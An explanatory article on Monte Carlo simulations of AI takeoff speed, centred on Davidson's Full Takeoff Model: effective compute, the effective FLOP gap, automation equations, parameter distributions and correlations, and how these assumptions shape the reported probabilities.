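# Monte Carlo models of AI takeoff and what they leave out

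## What a takeoff simulation is and how it produces a probability

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from doing a large part of human work to matching people at all of it, or far surpassing them. Its length matters because a ten-year takeoff would leave time to prepare, pass laws and learn from mistakes, while a ten-month takeoff would leave hardly any. Several researchers have built simulations to estimate that length. A takeoff simulation is a set of equations that calculates a duration from estimates, such as how fast computing power will grow. Because the estimates are uncertain, the researchers run the equations thousands of times with values drawn at random, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. If takeoff lasts less than a year in 15% of the runs, they report a 15% probability of a takeoff that short.

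Forecasters use this roundabout method because they lack a better way to get a probability. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting past fires, but nobody has watched an AI takeoff from beginning to end, so there are no past cases to count. The early part of one may have begun. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimated that AI was already speeding up AI progress to about 1.7 times its historical rate. Asking experts does not help much either. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date for human-level AI was either 2047 or 2116, depending on how the question defined it. Forecasters therefore break the question into smaller ones on which there is at least some evidence, and write down how the answers combine. *AI Futures Model* acknowledges that data support only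 some of its inputs and that the rest are intuitive guesses. It argues for modelling anyway because a forecaster has to weigh these things somehow, and a model lets other people see the weighing and change it.

### Distance and speed

The simplest version of the calculation comes from Tom Davidson, who published a report on takeoff speeds for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2023, along with a simulation called the Full Takeoff Model (FTM). Davidson measures takeoff as the time between when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and when it could readily automate 100%. A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the human brain does, and each task is weighted by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that using AI for the task would be profitable and that organisations could make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritised them.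 There must also be enough computing power to run the number of AI copies needed to replace the people now doing the work.

The 20% threshold is already high. World output is roughly 100 trillion dollars a year and about half of it pays for human labour, so AI that took over a fifth of that labour would be worth some 10 trillion dollars a year. Davidson concedes that the figure is fairly arbitrary. One isolated success, such as driverless cars, could meet a 5% threshold, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy. Davidson also measures takeoff by what AI could do, which he calls capabilities takeoff. Impact takeoff, the pace at which AI actually changes the world, may be quite different.

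To turn this into a calculation, Davidson places the 20% AI and the 100% AI on a single scale, effective compute. Compute means computing power, and researchers measure the compute used to train an AI system in FLOP (individual arithmetic operations). Better algorithms produce the same ability with fewer operations, so a count of operations alone understates progress. Effective compute corrects for this by multiplying the number of operations by the efficiency of the algorithms. If today's algorithms need a tenth of the operations that 2020's algorithms needed, one operation today counts as ten of the old ones.

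These quantities grow by such large factors that it is easier to count in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a factor of ten, two are a factor of a hundred, and half an OOM is a factor of about 3.2. Effective compute has several sources of growth that multiply together, so their OOMs can be added. In the slides for a talk, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, Davidson estimates that over the preceding decade, higher spending on the largest training runs added about 0.5 OOMs a year, cheaper computing 0.1 and better algorithms 0.4. The total is one OOM a year, a tenfold increase in effective compute.

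The distance to cross, called the effective FLOP gap, is how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than AI that can do 20% of them. Nobody could measure it when Davidson wrote, because neither system existed, and the indirect evidence gives quite different estimates. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training compute as its predecessor GPT-2. Davidson guessed, from playing with both, that crossing the gap might take two more improvements of that size, or about 5 OOMs. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence in humans suggest only about 2, though Davidson calls that extrapolation heroic, and it ignores the possibility that AI is much better suited to some tasks than to others. His best guess is 4 OOMs, and he considers anything from 1 to 8 plausible.

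With a distance and a speed, the duration follows as it would for a car journey:

$$\text{takeoff time in years} \approx \frac{\text{effective FLOP gap in OOMs}}{\text{average growth of effective compute in OOMs per year}}$$

A gap of 4 OOMs takes four years to cross at one OOM a year. This estimate is approximate, partly because training a capable AI is not quite the same as having the computers to run it everywhere.

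### Nine takeoffs

Davidson's slides give three values for each of the two inputs. The gap is 1, 3.5 or 8 OOMs. The speed is 2, 1.3 or 0.5 OOMs a year. The middle speed is a little above the historical rate because Davidson expected AI to help improve algorithms and chips, which would more than make up for slower growth in spending. The slides pair the small gap with the high speed and the large gap with the low speed, to show a fast case and a slow one. But a small gap could also go with slow growth. Suppose that each value is as likely as the other two, and that the size of the gap has no bearing on the speed. There are then nine equally likely takeoffs, with these durations:

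| Effective FLOP gap | At 2 OOMs a year | At 1.3 OOMs a year | At 0.5 OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 OOM | 0.5 years | 0.8 years | 2 years |
| 3.5 OOMs | 1.75 years | 2.7 years | 7 years |
| 8 OOMs | 4 years | 6.2 years | 16 years |

The nine takeoffs last from six months to 16 years. The median is 2.7 years, since four are shorter and four are longer. Two last less than a year, so the probability of a takeoff in under a year is 2 in 9, or about 22%. The 16-year takeoff raises the average to 4.5 years, well above the median. Distributions of takeoff length usually have this long tail on the slow side, which is one reason to look at the median first.

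A full simulation does the same thing with more inputs, called parameters. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the FTM has sixteen main parameters and about fifty additional ones. Even with only three values for each, a complete table would have around 3 × 10³¹ cells. The computer therefore draws one value for every parameter from a range the modeller has specified, calculates the resulting takeoff, records its length and starts again with new draws. Davidson did this 10,000 times.

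Modellers usually report the results as percentiles of takeoff duration. A tenth of the runs fall below the 10th percentile, and half fall below the 50th, which is the median. In Davidson's results the 10th percentile is 0.8 years, the 20th is 1.2, the 50th is 2.9 and the 90th is 12.5. A reader can estimate a probability from these figures. One year lies between the 10th and 20th percentiles, so between 10% and 20% of the simulated takeoffs took less than a year. The percentiles exclude more than a tenth of the runs, because in those runs AI could not automate all cognitive tasks before 2100.

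### What the probability measures

The 2 in 9 comes from putting the modeller's beliefs about the gap and the speed through an equation. It looks like an experimental result, but no one has observed this frequency.

Small changes to the table change the probability. Both takeoffs that last under a year depend on the gap of 1 OOM. If that gap is replaced with 2 OOMs, the figure Davidson drew from brain sizes, the shortest takeoff lasts exactly one year. The probability of a takeoff in under a year then falls from 22% to zero, though only an assumption has changed. With the original values, making the middle one in each set twice as likely as either extreme gives a probability of 3 in 16, or 19%. That weighting is arguably closer to what the words "median", "aggressive" and "conservative" on the slides imply. If small gaps always go with high speeds, as in the slides' pairings, only three takeoffs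 are left and one lasts under a year, so the probability is 33%.

More runs make the estimate more precise, but they do not make the assumptions behind it more accurate. If the true share under a modeller's assumptions is 22%, then 10,000 random draws will nearly always give an estimate within a percentage point of it, and a million draws will get closer still. In a review of the FTM for Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander described every number in the model as "at best an educated guess and at worst a wild guess". The simulation is still useful because it calculates what those guesses imply. Someone who believes that the gap is probably between 1 and 8 OOMs, and who has a similar range in mind for the speed, is committed to some probability of a very short takeoff, but most people could not say what it is without doing the calculation.

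Random draws capture doubt about the inputs but not about the equation, because every run uses the same one. The nine-cell table divides each gap by a constant average speed. If the three speeds are only starting speeds, and the speed doubles each time takeoff crosses another quarter of the gap because AI is doing more of the research, each takeoff lasts a little under half as long. The median drops from 2.7 years to 1.3. The number of takeoffs that last less than a year rises from two to four of the nine, which doubles the probability to 44% even though the gaps and starting speeds are the same.

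Forecasters call this second kind of doubt structural uncertainty, and it affects real models too. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) revised the AI Futures Model so that improved algorithms take effect only after a new training run, which lowered the estimated odds of a very fast takeoff.

### Five models and the intervals they time

The line of models begins with *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), usually known as Bio Anchors, which used comparisons with the human brain to estimate how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. According to Epoch AI's summary, it estimates how likely such AI is by a given year, so it doesn't estimate how long a takeoff would last. Davidson's FTM (2023) built on Cotra's estimates, added the help that AI gives to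 AI research, and estimated the time between AI that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can perform all of them. In April 2025, two supplements to *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of the next few years of AI, covered successive periods. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when a superhuman coder would arrive, and *Takeoff Forecast* continued from that point to artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. In August 2025, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (Davidson and Houlden) modelled how far and how fast AI could improve its own software without additional hardware. The AI Futures Project's model of December 2025 combined timelines and takeoff in one simulation. The project quotes takeoff figures for the period from the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace the whole coding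 staff of a leading AI project, to ASI.

Models use the word "takeoff" for different stretches of time, so their probabilities of a "fast" one can't be compared directly. Between 10% and 20% of Davidson's simulated takeoffs lasted less than a year. The AI Futures Model, run with the parameters of Eli Lifland, one of its authors, gives a 26% chance of a takeoff that short. Because the two models measure different intervals, the higher figure doesn't show that a fast takeoff became more likely between 2023 and 2025. Davidson's interval ends when AI could replace all human cognitive labour, and excludes the further step to superintelligence, which Davidson guessed would take less than another year. The later model's interval starts with the automation of one profession at one company and ends well beyond human ability. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*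 (2026) starts takeoff later still, at an AI that surpasses human researchers.

The same future can count as slow in one model and fast in another. Suppose that AI takes six years to go from performing 20% of cognitive tasks to performing all of them, that the Automated Coder arrives near the end of those six years, and that superintelligence follows ten months later. In Davidson's model that is a six-year takeoff, about twice the model's median. In the AI Futures Model it is a takeoff of less than a year.

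## Writing the equations: the Full Takeoff Model

Each of the nine takeoff times in the table was a gap divided by a constant speed. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model instead calculates the speed repeatedly, because AI that can do part of the world's research should make the next AI arrive sooner. Davidson explained the reasoning behind the model in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the software version, which Epoch coded and put on a website where visitors can enter their own inputs.

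### One time step

Each step starts from the largest AI training run in the world at that moment. Three quantities multiply together to give its effective compute:

$$\text{effective compute} = \text{software} \times \text{FLOP per dollar} \times \text{dollars spent on FLOP}$$

"Software" is the efficiency of the algorithms, FLOP per dollar measures the quality of the chips, and the last quantity is the training run's budget.

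The effective compute determines the share of cognitive tasks that AI can do, through a curve that Davidson chose in advance. The computer then calculates how much work the world gets done during the step, with AI doing some of the tasks and people the rest. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* lists three equations for this, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines human labour, capital (machines and equipment) and effective compute.

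Software research makes algorithms more efficient, hardware research makes chips better, and a richer world buys more chips. The next training run therefore has more effective compute, AI can do more tasks, and the calculation repeats. Extra effective compute also lets AI developers run more copies of AI on tasks AI has already taken over. General productivity grows at a rate that Davidson set beforehand, so AI in this model never speeds up research in other fields, such as medicine.

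The growth rates of the three quantities add up to the growth rate of effective compute. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy uses continuous growth rates, which matters for reproducing its results. A quantity growing at a continuous rate of 100% a year ends the year 2.7 times as large, because the growth compounds at every moment. Dividing a continuous rate by 2.3 converts it to OOMs a year.

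### What research spending buys

To get from research spending to better algorithms and chips, Davidson used what economists call a semi-endogenous growth model. In this kind of model, progress depends on all the research that people have done so far, and each improvement takes more effort than the last. If $R$ is cumulative research spending, $A$ is the efficiency of the algorithms or chips and $g$ stands for a growth rate, then

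$$A \propto R^{\,r} \qquad \text{and so} \qquad g(A) = r \times g(R)$$

The parameter $r$ is the number of times $A$ doubles when $R$ doubles. Davidson's estimates are about 5 for hardware and 1.25 for software. Each doubling of efficiency takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much research as the doubling before it, which is 15% more for hardware and 74% more for software.

The hardware estimate has reasonable data behind it. From 2006 to 2022, cumulative spending on semiconductor research grew by about 5.4% a year, and the FLOP per dollar of graphics chips grew by 28%. Dividing the second growth rate by the first gives 5.2. The same calculation for chips in general gives 7.1 for 1970 to 2008 and 4.3 for 2008 to 2018, so returns seem to have fallen.

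The software estimate is much less reliable. Davidson's full-length *Takeoff speeds report* starts from a single image recognition benchmark. Between 2012 and 2020, better algorithms halved the compute needed to reach a fixed score on it every 16 months. The report divides that rate of progress by the growth rate of computer vision research, which it infers from the number of people publishing papers, and gets about 2.5. Davidson then halved the result because researchers get quick feedback on image recognition and would probably make slower progress on a kind of AI that nobody has built before. Keeping 2.5 would bring the 100% AI forward by about three years and make takeoff faster.

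Two refinements to the model make progress even harder. The returns to research shrink towards zero as technology approaches its physical limits, and a hundred researchers working for one year achieve less than ten researchers working for ten years.

### Wake-up

When Davidson wrote, companies were investing tens of billions of dollars a year in AI. Davidson believed that AI well short of the 100% level could add tens of trillions a year to the world economy, and expected governments and investors to notice at some point and start spending as fast as they could. The model represents this "wake-up" as a switch, which flips when AI can readily automate 6% of tasks. (A footnote in the same report puts it at 3%.)

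Before wake-up, human labour in software research grows by 20% a year and the inputs to hardware research by about 4%. After wake-up, these rates rise to 25% and 17%. World spending on computing power grows by 22% a year. Davidson averaged this figure from the growth of the chip maker TSMC, munitions production in the Second World War and the time it takes to build a chip factory. *Takeoff speeds report* calls numbers like these "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

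The fastest growth comes from concentrating more of the world's computing power in the largest training run. In 2022 that run used a tiny share, and after wake-up the share grows by about 75% a year until it reaches a ceiling of roughly a tenth, when this source of growth ends. Davidson's summary also describes the increase as threefold each year, which would be a rate of 110%, but the speeds given below fit the lower figure.

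Wake-up has little effect on chip progress at first, because the equation uses cumulative spending and decades of earlier research make up most of that total. If growth in annual spending jumps from 5% to 17%, growth in the cumulative total rises gradually and takes about eight years to pass 10%. FLOP per dollar therefore doubles only about every three years at first. Davidson thought this forecast a little slow, since companies might respond with one large jump in spending. If cumulative spending also grew at 17%, returns of 5 would make FLOP per dollar grow by 85% a year and double in under ten months. Software has no such delay in the best-guess case. Cumulative spending grows at about 25%, so software improves by 31% a year and doubles every 2.2 years.

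A switch is a crude way to model investment, because nobody in the simulation decides whether a training run is worth its price. Later models have tried to do better. In the review *Comments from Ryan*, Greenblatt judged that one of them, Epoch AI's GATE, improved on its predecessors in modelling how companies earn money from automation and invest it in new chip factories.

### From effective compute to automated tasks

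In the best-guess case, AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks once a training run reaches 10³² effective FLOP, and all of them at 10³⁶. The 10³⁶ figure comes from Cotra's comparisons with the brain, plus one order of magnitude because Davidson's target is harder than Cotra's. For comparison, the largest training run Davidson knew of in July 2022 used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The rest of the curve follows a fixed rule. Each further OOM unlocks more tasks than the one before, and the distance from 1% of tasks to 20% is half the distance from 20% to 100%. With a gap of 4 OOMs, AI therefore reaches 1% at about 10³⁰. Davidson suspected that the distance from 1% to 20% was at least as long as the distance from 20% to 100%. But if AI that can do 100% of tasks needs relatively little compute, a distance that long would imply that the AI of 2022 could already add well over $500 billion a year to the economy,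 and AI revenues were far below that.

A shortage of computing power to run the AI copies rarely delays automation. Davidson estimates that by the time developers had trained the 100% AI, they could run around 10 trillion copies of it.

When AI takes over a share $x$ of the tasks, the people who used to do them move to the others, so each remaining human task gets $1/(1-x)$ times as many workers. If AI raises output on its own tasks by the same factor, total output rises by that factor too. But AI can raise output on its tasks by much more, because developers can run so many copies. The value of the extra output then depends on how much the human tasks limit total output.

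Davidson borrowed the equation for this from economics, where it goes by the name of a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. In a simplified form with many small tasks, total output is

$$Y = \left(\text{average of } y_i^{\,\rho} \text{ over all tasks}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

where $y_i$ is the output of task $i$. A negative $\rho$ means that a shortage in one task drags down the whole. Suppose that AI output on the automated tasks becomes unlimited. Raising a huge number to a negative power gives almost zero, so those tasks drop out of the average. What remains is the share $1-x$ of human tasks, each with output $L/(1-x)$, where $L$ is the number of workers. Total output is then $L(1-x)^{1/\rho-1}$. It was $L$ before automation, so the largest possible boost is

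$$\left(\frac{1}{1-x}\right)^{1-1/\rho}$$

Davidson's best guess for $\rho$ is −0.5, which makes the exponent 3. The boost therefore lies between $1/(1-x)$ and $1/(1-x)^3$:

| Share of tasks AI has automated | Minimum boost | Maximum boost |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.95 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |

The same formula applies to research if "output" means the amount of research done in a year. The choice of $\rho$ hardly matters at 20% automation, where the two limits are close together, but it matters much more at 75%, where they differ by a factor of 16. There is little evidence about the value of $\rho$.

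On its own, the formula would let output grow without limit as $x$ approached 100%. The FTM prevents this by reserving a fixed fraction of tasks for capital, which neither people nor AI can replace. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI with no additional machines would raise GDP about sixfold and hardware research about a hundredfold. The computing power used for experiments limits software research in the same way. Davidson also made research somewhat easier to automate than the rest of the economy, so AI that can do 20% of all tasks might already do 40% of research tasks.

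By a rough calculation, human investment alone would improve software by 31% a year and FLOP per dollar by about 23% at the start of takeoff, while spending on the largest run would grow by 97%. That adds up to 151%, or 0.66 OOMs, a year. If AI does 20% of research tasks and only keeps pace with the people it replaces, software and hardware progress speed up by a quarter, but the total rises to just 0.72 OOMs because most of the early growth comes from spending. If AI can do 75% of research tasks and the largest run has reached its ceiling, so that spending grows by only 22%, human investment alone would give 0.33 OOMs a year. With research going four times as fast, the total is 1.0.

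This sum leaves out automation's effect on GDP. If automation lifts world economic growth from 3% to 7% a year, spending on training also grows four percentage points faster. The sum also omits the fact that faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner, which the full model includes.

*Takeoff speeds report* estimates when AI's contribution to research starts to grow faster than the human contribution. In a version of the equations without bottlenecks, this happens when AI has automated about 25% of tasks for both software and hardware research, and about 45% for spending on chips. Bottlenecks would raise both thresholds somewhat. Takeoff, as Davidson defines it, therefore begins at about the point where automation starts to matter.

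### How wide is the gap?

*Takeoff speeds report* explains the effective FLOP gap with an image from the roboticist Hans Moravec. Cognitive tasks form a landscape in which height is how hard a task is for AI, and rising water is AI's growing ability. If the area of each piece of land reflects its economic value, the gap is how far the water must rise from covering a fifth of the land to covering the highest peak. Davidson weighted each kind of evidence about that distance from 1 to 5.

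| Evidence | Gap it suggests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling within one domain, such as GPT-2 to GPT-3 | about 5 OOMs | 3 |
| Differences between domains | about 5 OOMs | 4 |
| Human brain size and IQ | 2–3 OOMs | 3 |
| Animal brain size | about 3 OOMs | 2 |
| Horizon length | more than 5 OOMs | 2 |
| Difficulty of partly automating jobs | smaller, with no figure | 4 |

The estimate of 5 OOMs from GPT-2 and GPT-3 rests on one person's impression of the two models, neither of which was near the 20% threshold. The comparison also covers only language. *Takeoff speeds report* lowers the estimate to about 4 OOMs because later findings about how to train models more efficiently suggested that a step like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3 would take less compute.

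Benchmarks offer a way to compare different tasks. When the researcher Lukas Finnveden extrapolated the scores of GPT models, the first benchmark passed 90% about 4 to 5 OOMs before the last. Davidson subtracted about 1 OOM for better training methods, then added 2 because jobs vary more than language tests. Those 2 OOMs are a guess, and they make up a large part of the result.

The argument from brains starts with studies of brain scans and test scores, which suggest that a 10% larger brain goes with about 4.5 more IQ points. Multiplying brain size by ten takes 24 increases of 10%, which would add about 110 points, enough to raise an IQ from 45 to 155. Davidson took that to be roughly the difference between being able to do under 20% of cognitive tasks and being able to do all of them. An AI model ten times as large needs about a hundred times as much training compute, because it also needs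 more data, so the estimated gap is 2 OOMs.

Nearly every step in this calculation is weak. One standard deviation of brain volume is about 10%, so the calculation extends a pattern from ordinary human variation to a brain ten times the size. The correlation in the studies is modest, between about 0.2 and 0.4, and may not be entirely causal. Other choices that seem equally reasonable, such as starting from an IQ of 70 and ending at 125, reduce the gap to 1 OOM or even 0.5. AI also does not resemble a person with a low IQ. Even a pocket calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which someone with an IQ of 45 can't do mentally. Comparisons with animals have the same flaw, and they give different answers, 1 to 2 OOMs for chimpanzees and 4 to 6 for rats.

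Horizon length, a concept from Cotra's report, is roughly how long an AI must work on a task before its trainers can tell whether a change has improved the AI. Writing a sentence might have a horizon of seconds, and managing a project a horizon of months. Ten seconds and a month are about 5 OOMs apart. If short-horizon training is enough for 20% of tasks and the rest need long horizons, the gap therefore exceeds 5 OOMs. Davidson gave this argument little weight, because the concept's usefulness is debatable and an AI that can do 20% of tasks might need long-horizon training as well.

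The difficulty of partly automating jobs points the other way. An AI that writes presentations from a plan in a special format saves little time if a person has to prepare the plan. Davidson imagined 100 small tasks, with every job made up of 90 of them, and supposed that companies can't use AI in a job until the AI can do 80 of that job's tasks. AI would then have almost no effect until it could do most of the small tasks, and soon afterwards it could do whole jobs. This argument has one of the highest weights in the table, but it gives only the direction of the effect, not its size. It also depends on how companies organise work, which they could change if takeoff lasted long enough.

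The gap also has an upper limit. Davidson judged that a training run 300 times larger than the best of 2022, at about 10²⁷ effective FLOP, would still fall short of the 20% threshold, so if the 100% AI takes 10³⁶, the gap can be at most 9 OOMs. Davidson's best guess for the gap is 2 to 3 OOMs if the 100% AI needs only 10³⁰ FLOP, and 5 to 6 if it needs 10³⁸ or more.

Davidson settled on 4 OOMs partly by taking a weighted average of several estimates. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer's comments on the work, objects that several of these estimates are lower bounds and that averaging lower bounds makes no sense. If one argument shows that the gap is at least 2 OOMs and another shows that it is at least 5, the conclusion should be at least 5. The reviewer also rejects the evidence from single domains. AI passed the best human Go players when it still could not begin to do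 many other jobs, so the distance from a weak Go player to a champion reveals little about the distance between Go and a job like plumbing.

Both objections seem right, and both suggest a gap wider than 4 OOMs. The argument about partly automated jobs is the main reason to doubt that conclusion. The range of 1 to 8 OOMs reflects the evidence better than the best guess does.

### From eight years to twelve to five

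Given a single best guess for every input, the model produces a single takeoff. Davidson calculated its length in three ways, which shows how much each part of the model contributes.

The simplest version assumes that developers demonstrate AI but don't use it to automate work. Effective compute grows by about 0.7 OOMs a year at first, then by 0.4 once the largest run can't take a bigger share of the world's chips. The rising share covers 1 of the 4 OOMs in the gap. Better software, better chips and a larger supply of chips have to cover the other 3, which takes about 8 years at 0.4 OOMs a year. If the gap were 2 OOMs, they would have to cover only 1, and takeoff would last two or three years, about a third as long.

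The second calculation still leaves out automation but uses the simulation's fuller treatment of human investment. For example, factories need time to start producing new chip designs, and each year's chips only add to the existing stock. Takeoff lasts about 12 years in this calculation. Adding AI automation shortens takeoff to about 5 years.

Automation therefore makes takeoff roughly 2.5 times as fast, and a footnote in the Open Philanthropy report derives nearly the same ratio in a few lines. Let $u$ be the part of the journey that remains, running from 1 when AI has automated nothing to 0 when it has automated everything. Without help from AI, progress has a constant speed of 1, so the last fraction $f$ of the journey takes a time $f$. With help from AI, the speed is $1/u$. This matches the minimum boost in the table if $u$ is also the share of tasks that people still do. The time is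 then

$$\int_0^f u \, du = \frac{f^2}{2}$$

and the ratio of the two times is

$$\frac{f}{f^2/2} = \frac{2}{f}$$

Takeoff begins with 80% of tasks still to go, so $f$ is 0.8 and the ratio is 2.5. The derivation also shows that progress speeds up towards the end. Going from 20% to 50% of tasks takes 61% of the time, and the remaining half takes 39%.

The close agreement with the simulation is partly luck. If the speed followed the maximum boost, $1/u^3$, the same calculation would give a ratio of $4/f^3$, or nearly 8. Diminishing returns and shortages of capital keep the real model's ratio well below that. *Takeoff speeds report* compares five scenarios with and without automation, and the ratio varies from 1.7 in a slow one to 4.5 in one where the 100% AI needs relatively little compute. For the best-guess case it is 2.8, because that comparison puts takeoff without automation at 14 years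 instead of 12.

### What no run can change

Some assumptions belong to the equations themselves, so they are the same in every run.

One assumption of the Full Takeoff Model is that AI ability rises smoothly with effective compute. The curve can be steep, as in a run with a gap of 1 order of magnitude, but it has no breaks, so AI in the model can never jump across a gap of 6 orders of magnitude.

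The FTM also measures AI capability with a single number, effective compute. In the model, two systems with the same effective compute can do the same tasks, whether it comes from better algorithms or more chips. The equations leave out training data and practice environments, although a shortage of either could slow takeoff. The reviewer doubts that the effects of algorithms and chips simply multiply, citing measurements by Droppo and Elibol (2021) on two neural network designs. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, outperformed the older LSTM by a margin that grew with compute. The reviewer calculates that this advantage would grow by a factor of about 150 between 10²⁴ and 10³⁶ FLOP. The FTM's equation cannot represent this growth, which amounts to more than 2 OOMs from a single design change, or over half of Davidson's best-guess gap.

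The model also assumes that the 100% AI needs no new paradigm. It supposes that enough computing power could have trained this AI with the ideas of 2020, given a few years of experimentation, and that better algorithms only reduce the amount needed. The reviewer's counterexample is chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a language model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Such a trick can give a model abilities that it did not show before, and measuring how much computing power algorithms need to reach a fixed score won't capture that. The reviewer thought the gap was wider than Davidson estimated, but still expected such tricks to make takeoff faster than the FTM predicts.

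Finally, AI in the FTM takes over a task as soon as it is able to and has enough computing power, and the people it replaces start other work at once. This lack of delay matters most near the end of takeoff, when software may double within months. As the reviewer points out, growth can keep accelerating like that only if the delay between inventing an improvement and using it shrinks towards zero. That delay is zero from the start in the FTM's software equations.

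## Choosing the distributions and running the simulation

The Full Takeoff Model turns one set of inputs into one takeoff, and Davidson's best guesses give a takeoff of about five years. To get a probability, the modeller also has to decide how likely the other values of each input are and which values tend to go together. Davidson made those choices in 2023, and Epoch AI ran the model 10,000 times. Davidson's choices lowered the central estimate from five years to three.

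### From three values to a distribution

For nearly every parameter, Davidson chose a conservative value, a best guess and an aggressive value. An aggressive value makes takeoff faster, but it doesn't necessarily make advanced AI arrive sooner. For example, a narrow effective FLOP gap shortens takeoff, but if the compute needed for the 100% AI stays the same, it also makes the 20% AI harder to build. AI then starts to help with research later, so the 100% AI arrives later too.

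According to a footnote in the report for Open Philanthropy, the computer draws a value between the conservative value and the best guess half the time, and between the best guess and the aggressive value the other half. Each draw is log-uniform, which means that ranges with the same ratio between their endpoints are equally likely. For example, a log-uniform draw between 1 and 100 is as likely to fall between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100. The best guess is the median of the draws, because half fall below it and half above.

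The effective FLOP gap is a ratio, so a log-uniform draw spreads evenly over its OOMs. Suppose the three values are 1, 4 and 8 OOMs, the ends and middle of the range Davidson considered plausible. Half of the draws then spread evenly over the 3 OOMs below the best guess and half over the 4 OOMs above it, so the chance of a gap under 2 OOMs is one in six and the chance of one over 7 is one in eight. Unlike draws from a bell curve, these don't cluster around the best guess, and a gap between 1 and 1.5 OOMs comes up as often as one between 3.5 and 4. The rule also has hard limits, so a gap of 0.9 OOMs never comes up.

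Anyone rerunning the simulation should check this rule against the code, because the instructions for Epoch AI's public software, the *Full Takeoff Model*, describe the three values as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of a distribution. If so, a tenth of the draws for each parameter would fall outside the range from conservative to aggressive. With sixteen main parameters drawn independently, all of them would stay inside in $0.9^{16}$, or 19%, of runs. About four runs in five would then contain at least one value more extreme than Davidson's footnote allows.

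The one exception is the compute needed to train the 100% AI. Davidson took that distribution from Cotra's Bio Anchors report, raised it by one order of magnitude because the target was harder, and lowered from 10% to 4% the probability that training would take more compute than evolution did.

### Values that go together

If the computer drew every parameter independently, many runs would combine values that are unlikely to occur together, such as a boom in spending on AI software and stagnant spending on AI chips. Davidson therefore set rank correlations between groups of parameters. A rank correlation links the position of each draw within its own distribution, so when it is strong and positive, a draw near the top of one range usually comes with a draw near the top of the other, whatever the units.

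Davidson considered three of them the most important:

- Growth rates of investment in different areas of AI have a strong correlation, since a rush of money into one area would probably reach the others.
- Training requirements and the effective FLOP gap have a medium correlation. If the 100% AI needs some very expensive form of training, it is more likely that AI could do a fifth of all tasks with far less compute.
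- Training requirements and investment growth have a medium correlation in the opposite direction. If the 100% AI needs little compute, spending starts from a lower base and can grow faster.

Together, the last two tend to pair small gaps with high speeds. In the table of nine takeoffs, that pairing raised the share under a year from 22% to 33%. It leaves only the takeoffs of 0.5, 2.7 and 16 years, so the share over ten years also rises, from 11% to 33%, while the median stays at 2.7 years. Pairing the small gap with the low speed would leave takeoffs of 2, 2.7 and 4 years, none of them under a year. The same six numbers can therefore give a probability of a takeoff under a year from zero to 33%, depending on how the modeller combines them.

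The algebra is short. If $T$ is the length of takeoff, $G$ the gap and $S$ the average speed, then $\ln T = \ln G - \ln S$, and

$$\operatorname{Var}(\ln T) = \operatorname{Var}(\ln G) + \operatorname{Var}(\ln S) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(\ln G, \ln S)$$

When small gaps occur with high speeds, the covariance is negative, so the last term adds to the spread. In the nine-takeoff example, it nearly doubles the variance. The correlation between investment growth rates also widens the spread. The speed is a sum of several growth rates, and independent draws would often cancel out, with one high and another low, whereas correlated draws tend to be high or low together.

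Davidson suspected that the correlations were too strong, which would make both very short and very long takeoffs too common. The hard limits on each parameter have the opposite effect, because they rule out extreme values. These two errors may not cancel. A modeller who cares mainly about the chance of a very fast takeoff should rerun the simulation with weaker correlations, because the correlations affect the tails far more than the median.

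### Discarding runs that contradict the present

Some combinations of values imply things that were plainly false when Davidson wrote. If the 100% AI needs little compute and the gap between it and the 20% AI is wide, the 20% AI needs so little compute that the AI of 2022 should already have been doing a noticeable share of the world's work. If a run's values imply that AI can already readily automate more than 1% of the economy, or more than 5% of AI research and development, the simulation draws new values until they don't.

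The rule that links compute to tasks shows which runs fail the check. AI reaches 1% of tasks at one and a half gaps below the 100% AI, because the distance from 1% to 20% is half the distance from 20% to 100%. The largest training run Davidson knew of in 2022 used about 10²⁴·⁵ FLOP. So if the 100% AI needs $10^{N}$ FLOP, the gap has to satisfy

$$G < \frac{N - 24.5}{1.5}$$

For the best guess of 10³⁶, the limit is about 7.7 OOMs, which excludes almost no draws. For 10³⁰, it is about 3.7 OOMs. At that limit, with the illustrative range of 1 to 8 OOMs and ignoring correlations, more than half of the first draws would fail the check, and the median gap among those that pass would be about 2.3 OOMs. Across the whole simulation, the check lowers the median gap from 4 OOMs to 3.3.

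The redraw changes every parameter except the training requirements. Cotra had already shifted that distribution upwards because AI did not seem close to being transformative, and Open Philanthropy's report notes that adjusting it again would count the same evidence twice. Counterintuitively, AI's small economic impact in 2022 therefore makes the simulated takeoffs faster, because when a low training requirement conflicts with a wide gap, the simulation keeps the requirement and draws a narrower gap.

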